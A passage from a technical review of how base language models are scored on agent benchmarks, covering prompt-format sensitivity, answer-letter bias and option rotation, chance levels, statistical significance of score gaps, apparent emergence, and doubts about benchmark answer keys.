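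Many harnesses let a model retry after a bad action, so the real chances would be better than this. Still, the JSON test in ASAP shows how much a format that doesn't suit a base model can lower its score on real tasks.

The two teams also handle the model's reasoning differently. ASAP lets the model reason in free text and continue directly into a command. Yu and colleagues' bridge supplies the opening of a tool call, so the model can't reason first. When they had the model write a short plan beforehand, the share of readable actions fell from 56% to 38%, because the plan gave the model more transcript to continue. They built this bridge for runs that begin just before the decisive step, and they don't say whether the runs from a bare task used the same prompt.

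Server faults can also produce scores of zero. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, a model scored zero while the server was overloaded and 34.7% when they reran it. They then capped the load and deleted the affected results.

Running the five zero-scoring models in ASAP without borrowed steps would do much to settle the dispute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be the most informative to test, because its post-trained version is the strongest of the six. If the base model still solved nothing in a format that suits it, Qwen would look like an exception.

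## How much do prompt format and option order move the score?

A test has format sensitivity if a model's score changes when the separators, labels, capitals, wording or option order change but the questions, options and correct answers stay the same. For example, a model might answer the question about the date-parsing bug correctly when its options are labelled A to D but not when they are labelled 1 to 4. On ordinary benchmarks, such changes often move a score by several points and occasionally by dozens, which is enough to change which of two models scores higher.

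### Separators, labels and capitals

An early systematic measurement came from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts by varying the characters after a field name such as "Passage", the characters between fields, the capitals and the way options are numbered. Their tool, FormatSpread, samples some of these layouts, scores the model under each, and reports the gap between the best and the worst:

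spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ) − minᵢ m(pᵢ),

where m(pᵢ) is the accuracy with layout pᵢ. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and kept the demonstrations and their order fixed. Most of the models were base models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families.

With ten layouts per task, the median spread between the highest and lowest scores was 7.5 points. With 320 layouts and one demonstration, the median for the largest Llama 2 model was 17.1 points. Testing more layouts can widen this gap but not narrow it, so the spread is hard to interpret without knowing how many layouts were tested.

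One of the largest differences came from a task in which the model sorted short passages into four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3% when a colon followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the colons probably led the model to choose one rare type for nearly every passage.

Scoring a model by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, instead of matching its written answer, removes a good part of the effect of format, but not all of it. When Sclar and colleagues made a single small change to a layout, accuracy moved by at least 5 points in 24% of cases if they matched written answers and in 11% if they compared probabilities.

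For anyone choosing between checkpoints, the ranking matters more than the absolute scores. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, it trailed by at least 2 points under a different layout 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. More test questions wouldn't have removed those reversals, because each lead was a real difference under its own layout.

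Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, changed only the character that separates the demonstrations, trying 30 characters on MMLU. The gap between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B, and any of the three models could rank first, depending on the character. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?".

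These ranges exaggerate the risk in practice. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Few evaluators would separate their examples with question marks, and the line break was among the characters that worked well. All of these models were also post-trained. Su and colleagues recovered much of the loss by naming the separator in the prompt, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points, but a base model may not use such an instruction.

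*No Second Run* (2026), a more recent report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes the training of 801-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. The team scored the base model's checkpoints under several protocols, which differed in the number of demonstrations, the form of the final answer and the readout. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the protocol that gave the highest score changed during pre-training. A developer who tracks a run with one fixed prompt could therefore mistake a change in how the model handles that prompt for a change in its programming ability.

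Neither Sclar and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested next-step questions. The closest evidence is from ASAP, where changing the log's format moved two base models' scores on real bugs by nearly 30 points.

### Preferring a letter or preferring a place

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its letter or its place in the list. A simple way to measure it is to move the correct answer to A in every question, then to B, and so on. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did this on MMLU without demonstrations. The table shows three of the base models they tested and one post-trained version. The last column is the standard deviation of the four scores before it.

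| Model | Original order | Key always A | Key always B | Key always C | Key always D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% | 9.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 2.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% | 8.0 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct (post-trained) | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% | 12.8 |

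LLaMA-30B scores 27 points higher when the correct answer is always A than when it is always D. The two Falcon models score almost the same on the ordinary test, but the base model is biased toward C and its post-trained version toward D. A base model's letter bias is evidently a poor guide to its bias after post-training.

Each model's ordinary score is within about a point of the average of its four moved-key scores, because MMLU's keys are spread across the letters. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found the same on a test for teachers, where some models tended to avoid D. Balanced keys stop a model from benefiting from a letter bias, but the bias still pulls its score towards chance.

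For their main measure, Zheng and colleagues computed the share of questions the model got right when the correct answer was A, did the same for the other letters, and took the standard deviation of these shares. Counting how often a model picks each letter is simpler, but the counts are misleading if the correct answer is A more often than D.

In an ordinary question A always comes first, so a model that picks A too often may like the letter or may like the first place. Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate these causes, and reported the clearest figures for GPT-3.5 on MMLU:

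- They shuffled the letters, so that the first option might carry the letter C. The bias towards particular letters hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points against 5.5 before.
- They removed the letters and had the model give the text of its choice. The standard deviation fell to 1.0.

They concluded that most of the bias comes from an option's letter and that any preference for its position is weaker and irregular. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) disputes the first piece of evidence, because the effect of shuffling varied too much between models to rule out a preference for position. Replacing the letters with rare symbols didn't settle the matter, because the models still favoured some symbols and the bias changed unpredictably.

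The results for base models also fit a mixture of causes. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, though a smaller one, after Zheng and colleagues removed the option letters. Removing the letters also usually lowered accuracy, so it isn't much of a remedy. Demonstrations aren't much of a remedy either, since LLaMA-30B avoided C with no examples and favoured it with five.

### Rotating four options

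An evaluator can cancel most of the bias without knowing its cause. Yu and colleagues use cyclic rotation, in which each option appears once under every letter and the evaluator averages the option's probabilities across the orders. With four options, rotation requires four orders instead of all 24.

In the table below, a made-up model answers the question about the date-parsing bug with the options in four orders. The letter in brackets is the option's letter in that order.

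| Option | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the work | **0.42** (A) | 0.13 (D) | 0.17 (C) | 0.28 (B) | 0.25 |
| Add a check for an empty string (the key) | 0.38 (B) | **0.62** (A) | 0.27 (D) | 0.27 (C) | **0.38** |
| List the files again | 0.11 (C) | 0.17 (B) | **0.40** (A) | 0.14 (D) | 0.21 |
| Delete the test | 0.08 (D) | 0.08 (C) | 0.17 (B) | **0.31** (A) | 0.16 |

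The model picks A in all four orders, so a single order would give the right answer only if the correct option were labeled A. A vote over the four orders would be a four-way tie. Averaging each option's probability over the orders gives the right answer, because the model gives the correct option more probability than it gives the other options when they have the same letter.

These probabilities come from a simple formula that Zheng and colleagues use to describe the bias. The model's preference for a letter multiplies its judgement of the option, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

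p(ℓ | order r) ∝ prior(ℓ) × judgement(option under ℓ in order r).

Here the prior is 0.45 for A, 0.25 for B, and 0.15 each for C and D, and the judgements of the four options are 0.25, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15. The last column is close to the judgements. Averaging the log probabilities instead would recover the judgements exactly if the formula holds.

The formula also allows a method that needs only about 1.15 passes per four-option question instead of four. Averaging the logarithms by letter instead of by option cancels the judgements and leaves the prior. Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior from rotations of about 5% of the questions, then run the rest once and divide each letter's probability by its prior. In order 1 above, this gives 0.42/0.45 = 0.93 for submitting and 0.38/0.25 = 1.52 for the key. The method assumes that the model's preference for each letter is much the same from question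 to question, which would need checking on agent runs that vary greatly in length.

Full rotation may also take less compute than it seems. In a prompt like the one for the Abkhazia question, the demonstrations and the run come before the options, so a server that can reuse its work on a shared beginning has to reprocess only the list of options for each new order.

Yu and colleagues measured how rotating the answer options affects the scores of recent base models. When the models reasoned before answering the DeepSWE questions, average accuracy rose from 37.2% with one option order to 41.1% with four. The change ranged from a loss of 0.5 points for Nemotron-Nano to a gain of 8.1 for Tencent's Hy3. The correct answer appeared equally often in each of the four positions, so an unbalanced test can't explain the gain.

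Some of the gain may come from combining four attempts rather than from reducing bias. Each order was a separate request with its own written reasoning, and combining several attempts often improves accuracy by itself. Asking the same question four times in one order would show how much of the gain comes from this.

Rotation also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Hy3 with one option order but fell just behind it with four, and Kimi K2 likewise fell behind Nemotron-Super. In both pairs, the model that fell behind does better on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. Calculated from the published scores, the rank correlation with the post-trained results is 0.93 for one order and 0.87 for four. With ten models, this difference comes from two close pairs and could easily be luck, but it means the case for rotation here rests on accuracy, not better ranking. Yu and colleagues advise reporting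 the reading method with the score.

### Swapping two options

Some evaluators ask two-option questions in both orders and count an answer as correct only if the model picks the better option both times. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to Taste-Bench, a test in which a model chooses between two directions an agent could take. A model that guesses independently each time scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 25%. A model that always picks the first option scores 0%, because it is wrong in one of the two orders on every question.

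Pan and colleagues also report the ordinary average over the two orders, under which both of those models would score 50%. The two figures together give the share of questions on which the order decided the answer. Let S be the strict score and M the average. A question the model gets right both times adds fully to both scores, while a question it gets right once adds half to M and nothing to S. The share it gets right only once is therefore

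2(M − S).

A model with a strict score of 40% and an average of 60% answered 40% of the questions correctly in both orders, 40% in only one order, and 20% in neither.

The 25% figure assumes that the two guesses are independent, which may not be true. A model that always picks the longer option picks the same option after the swap. If the better direction is the longer one half the time, that model scores 50% without understanding anything. The swap test detects a preference for a position or a label, but not shallow habits based on the content of the options.

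The strict rule works even when a model returns only text, whereas averaging requires the model's probabilities. But the strict rule doesn't extend well to longer lists of options. With four options, a model that guesses would be right in all four rotations on only 0.4% of the questions, and a good model would lose credit for the whole question if it got one rotation wrong.

### A common prompt or the best prompt for each model

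Rotating the order of the answer options treats every model alike, but an evaluator can't average over every possible prompt layout in the same way. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to give every model the same prompt or give each one a prompt that suits it.

*No Second Run* compares 801-30B-A3B with six other base models on 13 benchmarks. The default settings use no demonstrations on 11 of the benchmarks, and the models write their answers out in full. The team found Gemma-4-26B-A4B's results unusually sensitive to the prompt, which it attributed to the model's limited ability to follow instructions. So for this model only, the team tried several prompts and protocols and reported the highest score on each benchmark.

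Gemma still came last, with an average of 55.7%, almost 9 points behind the next model. The exception favoured Gemma, so its last place is more convincing than under the default prompt. But the comparison doesn't show how much the other models would have gained from the same search. 801-30B-A3B finished second with 73.13% and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning third with 73.07%, so a slightly better prompt for either could decide their order.

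Using the same prompt for every model lets other people repeat the test and prevents anyone from quietly spending more effort on the prompt for their own model. But Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so any single choice helps some models and hurts others. Prompts without demonstrations probably favour base models that saw a lot of instruction data in pre-training.

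Choosing the best prompt for each model fits the purpose of these tests better. Post-training will teach the model a format anyway, so a developer wants to know what the model can do once the format is no longer an obstacle. *No Second Run* gives this reason for taking the highest score over several protocols when tracking its own checkpoints. The same reason would apply to every model in the comparison.

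Taking the highest of several scores biases the result upwards, because some of the differences are luck. On a benchmark with 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If four prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of the four scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. The actual bias is smaller because the prompts share the same questions, but it grows with the number of prompts. An evaluator can avoid it by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring the model on another.

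The fairest approach is probably for the evaluator to give every model the same list of candidate prompts, choose among them by the same rule on separate questions, and report the median score as well as the best. A large gap between the two scores would suggest that the model's rank depends on its prompt.

### OLMES and later practice

OLMES, a standard for testing base models proposed by the Allen Institute for AI, follows a similar idea with only two candidates. Gu and colleagues wrote it because published scores for the same model and test often disagreed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, one public leaderboard put Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B less than a point apart, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta's own figures put them 11 points apart, at 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 demonstrations, but the leaderboard scored the text of each option and Meta scored the letters.

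OLMES fixes these choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Its main rules are:

- Most questions start with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", and the exact prompts are public.
- Each letter in the list of options has a space before it, so that it is the same token as the letter in the answer.
- Every question in a benchmark follows the same five demonstrations, chosen by hand for quality and with their answers spread over the letters. Two line breaks separate them.
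- Option-text scoring uses a set correction for each benchmark, either for length or for how likely the option's wording is by itself, or none. Over the 15 models tested, the set choice was on average at most 1.1 points below the best one.
- The evaluator scores every model by letter and by option text, and reports the higher score.

The last rule matters most, because using only one format would have understated what some models could do. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letter and 69.0% by option text, while the weakest models scored near chance by letter and did better by text. Gu and colleagues also found that scores stayed stable with slightly different wording or different demonstrations, as long as the other rules were kept.

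Evaluators have not settled on these rules. *No Second Run* also includes ARC-Challenge, but it gives no demonstrations, lets the model write up to 16,384 tokens and matches the final answer, so its scores can't be compared with OLMES scores. Evaluators may differ partly because OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions scored by probability and leaves written answers and reasoning to later work. Luan and colleagues proposed a plain "Problem:" and "Solution:" layout for base models that fills some of that gap.

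OLMES would need changes to fit agent questions, since it limits a prompt to 2,048 tokens and even the shorter APTBench questions start at about 4,000. The existing agent tests also differ on most of what OLMES standardizes, including the number of demonstrations, how the model's answer is read and how prompts that are too long are handled. A standard for next-step questions would have to set rules for these, as well as for the order of the options and the layout of the recorded run.

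## What does a score near chance mean?

A model that scores near chance may be unable to judge the options, or it may recognise the better option but fail to connect it with its letter. The prompt may also leave out something the model needs. APTBench's results contain likely examples of all three.

### Chance levels and scores in APTBench

Qin and colleagues give the number of options for only some question types. Questions about the next research step have six, and questions about report outlines have seven (the reference outline and six damaged versions). Questions about finished reports and bug locations have four.

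A citation question lists six statements and has 41 possible answers, so a model that picked one at random would score 2.4%. A real model is unlikely to guess so evenly. A model that always writes a single letter would be right on a sixth of the questions with one correct statement and on none of the others. Its expected score would be between 0% and 16.7%, depending on the share of questions with one correct statement.

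The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 14 base models that Qin and colleagues tested.

| Question type | Questions | Options | Chance level | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next research step, English | 614 | 6 | 16.7% | 41.69% | 86.64% |
| Next research step, Chinese | 417 | 6 | 16.7% | 25.66% | 79.38% |
| Report outline | 298 | 7 | 14.3% | 13.76% | 88.26% |
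| Finished report, English | 111 | 4 | 25% | 27.27% | 94.55% |
| Finished report, Chinese | 103 | 4 | 25% | 21.36% | 89.32% |
| Citation, English | 173 | 41 possible answers | 2.4% | 3.47% | 54.34% |
| Citation, Chinese | 189 | 41 possible answers | 2.4% | 0.53% | 25.40% |
| Bug location | 283 | 4 | 25% | 22.26% | 33.57% |
| Installation plan | 437 | Not stated | Unknown | 14.19% | 90.16% |
| Installation error | 147 | Not stated | Unknown | 17.01% | 85.71% |
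| Next step in fixing a bug | 243 | Not stated | Unknown | 27.16% | 60.91% |
| Choice of fix | 232 | Not stated | Unknown | 24.14% | 65.95% |
| Choice of test | 1,060 | Not stated | Unknown | 21.42% | 29.15% |

The scores give some idea of the missing option counts. A language model wrote two or three wrong installation plans of each of three kinds, so there would be seven to ten options, including the correct plan, if the test used them all. The lowest score, 14.19%, is almost exactly one in seven. On the questions about fixes and tests, many models score close to 25%, as they would by guessing among four options.

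The number of options matters most for the questions that ask for the next step in fixing a bug. The published example has three options. If all the questions do, chance is 33.3%, and GLM-4.5's score of 33.74% is about what guessing would produce. If they have four, chance is 25%, and the same score is clearly above it. The number could also vary between questions, because the distractors come from later steps of the run.

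The next table shows some of the individual scores, with the models in order of their software average.

| Base model | Next research step, English | Next step in fixing a bug | Bug location | Software average | Research average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 86.64% | 52.26% | 33.57% | 52.56% | 53.12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.04% | 58.02% | 30.04% | 50.01% | 66.42% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 81.60% | 60.91% | 33.57% | 49.93% | 61.56% |
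| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.31% | 55.14% | 28.33% | 49.15% | 61.47% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.27% | 39.92% | 28.98% | 41.85% | 51.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.94% | 52.67% | 25.09% | 41.62% | 42.35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 73.13% | 53.50% | 22.26% | 41.60% | 45.55% |
| GLM-4.5 | 85.50% | 33.74% | 26.50% | 40.27% | 58.64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.48% | 41.98% | 28.98% | 38.75% | 40.50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 78.01% | 50.62% | 25.09% | 34.86% | 43.20% |
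| Gemma3-27B | 73.13% | 46.50% | 28.98% | 34.69% | 41.25% |
| SmolLM-3B | 48.70% | 32.51% | 23.67% | 24.34% | 27.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.09% | 27.16% | 26.15% | 24.27% | 28.52% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 41.69% | 30.45% | 23.32% | 22.73% | 25.07% |

The averages give every question type equal weight, including the written answers, where guessing scores almost nothing. If the unstated numbers of answer options are seven for the two installation types and four for the rest, a model that guessed throughout would average about 16% on software but only 9% on research.

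Every model beats chance on the next research step, but that doesn't take much planning. A model that can rule out three of the six options and guesses among the rest will score 33%, and one that can rule out four will score 50%. Llama3.2-3B's 41.69% could come from rejecting broken tool calls and endings that are obviously too early. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) controls for this by pairing each question with the options of another question. A model that relies on the question should fall to chance. For APTBench, an evaluator could replace the recorded run with one from a different query. If a model still scored well above chance (16.7%), it would be able to reject wrong options without seeing the right run.

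### How large a gap needs to be

Two models can also differ by luck, since each has answered only a limited set of questions. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error estimates how much the score would typically vary across new sets of similar questions. For a score near 53% on the 243 questions about fixing bugs, it is √(0.53 × 0.47/243), or about 3.2 points. If two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 4.5 points here. A common rule is to treat a gap as a real difference only if it is at least roughly two standard errors, which is about 9 points here.

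| Question type | Models compared | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step in fixing a bug | Qwen3-8B over Qwen3-4B | 10.7 points | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Next step in fixing a bug | Seed-OSS-36B over Kimi K2 | 8.7 points | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Next step in fixing a bug | GLM-4.5-Air over GLM-4.5 | 6.2 points | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Next research step, English | GLM-4.5 over GLM-4.5-Air | 11.2 points | 2.3 | 5.0 |
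| Next research step, English | Kimi K2 over GLM-4.5 | 1.1 points | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Choice of fix | Kimi K2 over DeepSeek-V3 | 16.0 points | 4.5 | 3.5 |

By this rule, GLM-4.5 is better than GLM-4.5-Air at choosing research steps, but the reverse order on bug-fixing steps could be luck. A reader who looks through the whole table for gaps needs a stricter rule, because 14 models make 91 pairs. If all the models were equally good, four or five pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can apply Holm's correction to all the pairs, which requires the largest gap to reach about 3.5 standard errors. In the table above, only GLM-4.5's lead on research steps and Kimi K2's lead on fixes are that large.

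These standard errors are too large in one way and too small in another. They are too large because the models answered the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which removes much of the noise when they find the same questions easy or hard. If b is the share of questions that only the first model gets right and c the share that only the second gets right, then

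SE of the gap = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Seed-OSS-36B got 148 of the 243 bug-fixing steps right and Kimi K2 got 127, a gap of 8.6 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points. Pairing the models' answers question by question could reduce it. If Seed alone was right on 31 steps and Kimi alone on 10, the standard error would fall to 2.6 points and the gap would be quite convincing. If those numbers were 70 and 49 instead, it would stay near 4.5. The published tables contain only totals, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth. Pairing is unlikely to help much near chance, because models that guess independently don't tend to get the same questions right.

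The standard errors are too small because several questions can come from the same run. The Abkhazia run yields three questions about the next step, and a model that misreads the search results may get more than one wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction that adds the covariance between questions in the same group. If each run supplies m questions and the correlation between their results is r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With three questions per run and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 26% larger.

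### Missing ability, missing information or trouble with letters

The models score almost the same as each other on locating bugs and choosing tests. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more than 100 times as large as Qwen3-4B, but it gets 24.91% on the tests, slightly below Qwen3-4B's 25.00%. DeepSeek-V3.1 answers 84% of the English research questions correctly by letter, so an inability to use letters can't explain its score on the tests.

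The questions are a more likely cause. The three wrong locations overlap the lines that the human programmer changed, so a model may be able to locate the bug but not the exact start and end of the marked passage. The prompt for choosing a test contains the bug report and the candidate tests, but not the project's code. Some answer keys are also defective, which would lower even a good model's score.

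For small models, the answer letters are a more plausible obstacle. A model has to decide which option is best and then find the letter next to it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) named this second skill symbol binding and found that it varies greatly between language models. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, was good at it, and generally answered much more accurately when it saw lettered options than when the evaluator scored each answer's text separately. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats deciding and binding as two stages.

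To separate knowing an answer from choosing its letter, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses a question that requires almost no knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. A model that can copy "yellow" but can't pick A has trouble with the format. Running the same task on successive checkpoints can show when a model learns to answer by letter.

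An agent test could include a similar control. After the date-parsing run, the prompt would state that the next step is to add a check for an empty string, then give the usual four options. If a model scored near chance on this control, it would be struggling with the format or length of the prompt, and its score on the real questions would be weak evidence about its planning. If it did well on the control but badly on the real questions, weak judgement would be a much better explanation for the low score.

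How the evaluator reads a model's answer can also push a score towards chance. On the DeepSWE questions, the models that Yu and colleagues tested scored barely above chance when the evaluator compared option texts, but much better when it compared option letters. In the OLMES study, however, the weakest models did better with option texts.

A score reliably below chance, unlike one near chance, means that the model consistently prefers wrong answers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed small Pythia models through training on a choice between two names. Accuracy fell below 50% for a while and then recovered. At the low point, the models had learned something that favored the wrong name.

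SmolLM-3B's score of 21.42% on the choice of test may reflect a systematic preference for wrong answers. With four options, chance is 25%, and the score is 2.7 standard errors below that. This calculation doesn't account for several questions being about the same bug. The model might favor some feature of the failed tests or a letter that is seldom correct.

### The jump from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B

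Qin and colleagues base their claim about a minimum model size for agent ability on the Qwen3 series. The software average rises from 24.27% at 1.7 billion parameters to 38.75% at 4 billion, then levels off at about 41.6% for the two larger models. Across the same four models, the research average rises from 28.52% to 40.50%, then to 42.35% and 45.55%.

The jump is very uneven across question types.

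| Question type | How the model answers | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation error | Letter | 17.01% | 61.90% | +44.9 |
| Installation plan | Letter | 35.47% | 71.85% | +36.4 |
| Report outline | Letter | 20.13% | 56.04% | +35.9 |
| Next research step, Chinese | Letter | 36.45% | 68.59% | +32.1 |
| Next research step, English | Letter | 53.09% | 72.48% | +19.4 |
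| Next step in fixing a bug | Letter | 27.16% | 41.98% | +14.8 |
| Next installation command | Written | 19.93% | 31.64% | +11.7 |
| Short research answer, Chinese | Written | 26.09% | 31.88% | +5.8 |
| Next command in fixing a bug | Written | 17.84% | 22.82% | +5.0 |
| Short research answer, English | Written | 30.66% | 30.19% | −0.5 |

The six largest gains are all on lettered questions, as we would expect if the larger model were mainly better at using letters. But the smaller model scores 53.09% on English research steps, so it can clearly choose a letter from a list of six, which counts against that as a full explanation. The three largest gains are on questions whose options are long plans, most of them edited copies of each other. Qwen3-1.7B may be unable to keep track of several similar plans, which would be partly a format problem and partly a real weakness that also affects its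 work as an agent.

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern either. SmolLM-3B and Llama3.2-3B are closer in size to Qwen3-4B than to Qwen3-1.7B, yet they score about the same as the smaller model. Qin and colleagues attribute such differences to training data. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a 2-billion-parameter base model that comes close to Qwen3-4B on an extended version of APTBench. Tencent's Youtu Lab built this model and helped build APTBench, so the model's training data may be unusually similar to the benchmark. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

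There is also only one trained model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when small models of the same size were trained on addition with different random seeds, their results on longer sums fell into separate clusters. If something similar happens with agent questions, part of the jump could be due to luck in one training run.

### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

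A sudden jump can also come from the way an evaluator measures success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism with a hidden score Zₛ for a model of size s and a pass mark τ. The benchmark reports only

Aₛ = P(Zₛ > τ),

the probability of passing. If Zₛ rises steadily but starts far below τ, the reported score stays flat and then climbs quickly.

A model gets a multiple-choice question right only when it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than every other option. The table shows invented probabilities for the date-parsing bug question at five checkpoints.

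| Checkpoint | Probability of the key | Probability of the strongest distractor | Bits for the key | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 3.32 | No |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 2.47 | No |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.89 | No |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 1.56 | No |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.29 | Yes |

A model can improve on a question at every checkpoint but answer it correctly only at the last. Over hundreds of questions, the switches to correct answers usually come at different checkpoints, so accuracy rises gradually. Accuracy jumps when many questions require a skill the model lacks, such as symbol binding, and the model then learns it.

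Exact matching has a stronger effect of this kind because every token has to be right. A model that gets each token of a 20-token command right with probability 0.90 writes the whole command correctly about 12% of the time. At 0.95, this rises to about 36%.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported cases of emergence came from such measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews this claim and the replies to it. The current view is more mixed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some cases, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures. For example, the clusters in the addition experiment remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous error score.

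*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the argument on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. All three stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss fell below roughly the same point, and then improved.

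This shows that the jump isn't just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. But if these probabilities are for answer letters, learning to use letters could produce the same turning point in all three measures. To rule this out, an evaluator should also measure the probability of the correct option's text, in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on letters.

Qin and colleagues report one measure that gives partial credit, the ROUGE score for short research answers. From Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, it rises from 46.03% to 49.69% in English and from 42.26% to 51.11% in Chinese. These gains are modest compared with the jumps on lettered plans. The probabilities of the correct letters at several model sizes would show whether the lettered questions have a real threshold.

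### GLM-4.5's score of zero

GLM-4.5 got none of the 241 bug-fixing commands right, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 26.97% of them. Bad luck can't explain this, because even if GLM-4.5 wrote the exact command only 1.25% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of scoring zero.

GLM-4.5's zero on these questions also drops it below the smaller GLM-4.5-Air in the ranking. If it had scored the same as GLM-4.5-Air on them, its software average would be 43.64% instead of 40.27%.

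Qin and colleagues don't explain the result, but a general lack of ability is very unlikely. In their other tests, GLM-4.5 had the highest score of any model on the next installation command, 43.17%, so it can write commands. Long prompts aren't a general problem for it either, since it picks the best finished report 57% of the time in English and 76% in Chinese from prompts of similar length. It also later fixed some real bugs from start to finish in ASAP.

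That leaves a problem with the output format or the test run. GLM-4.5 may have wrapped its commands in a tool-call format from its training, which exact matching would reject. The run itself could also have failed, as happened to Yu and colleagues when an overloaded server produced a false zero. According to their repository, Qin and colleagues ran GLM-4.5 through a server program called SGLang and GLM-4.5-Air through another called vLLM. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 also ran through SGLang and scored normally, so SGLang alone doesn't explain the result.

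A few checks would probably settle it:

- Read the raw outputs. Empty outputs would suggest a server fault, and correct commands inside extra markup would suggest a format failure.
- Score the tool name and arguments separately, after removing any markup. A large rise in the score would also suggest a format failure.
- Compare the probabilities that GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air give to the recorded commands. If GLM-4.5's are as high or higher, it probably has the ability and the test failed to measure it.
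- Run GLM-4.5 again on the same questions through vLLM. If the score recovers, the first run was at fault.

If the model's outputs were readable commands that would do the wrong thing, and it also assigned low probabilities to the recorded commands, the score of zero would be evidence of a real weakness on these questions.

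## Is the option marked correct really the best next step?

A good next step makes the agent more likely to finish the task. If h is the run so far and a is a possible next step, the value of that step is

V(h, a) = P(the agent finishes the task | h, a),

and the best option is the one with the highest value. A recorded run that ended in success shows only that the recorded step had a value above zero. Another option might have been just as good or better, and nobody can tell unless an agent tries it.

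One of APTBench's published questions, about an agent repairing a bug, has these options:

- Run the reproduction script again to see whether the bug is gone (the key).
- Fix the `estimate_type` method so that it returns the correct integers.
- Check whether the changes affect any other tests.

The agent has apparently just changed the code. Rerunning the script makes sense, but so does looking for other tests that the change might have broken, and many programmers would do both. The option to fix `estimate_type` is even harder to count as wrong, because Qin and colleagues took it from a later step of the same successful run, where the agent itself planned that fix. If the mistake was already visible in the code, a more capable model could reasonably choose to fix it straight away, and would lose the point.

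For web research, the instructions for writing distractors state that the recorded step "may not be the only correct one" and tell the language model to avoid other good steps as far as possible. This warning is included when the recorded step is a search or a page visit, but not when it is ending the task. When the recorded step is to end the task, checking one more source can therefore count as a mistake even if the evidence so far is thin.

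### The audit of APTBench

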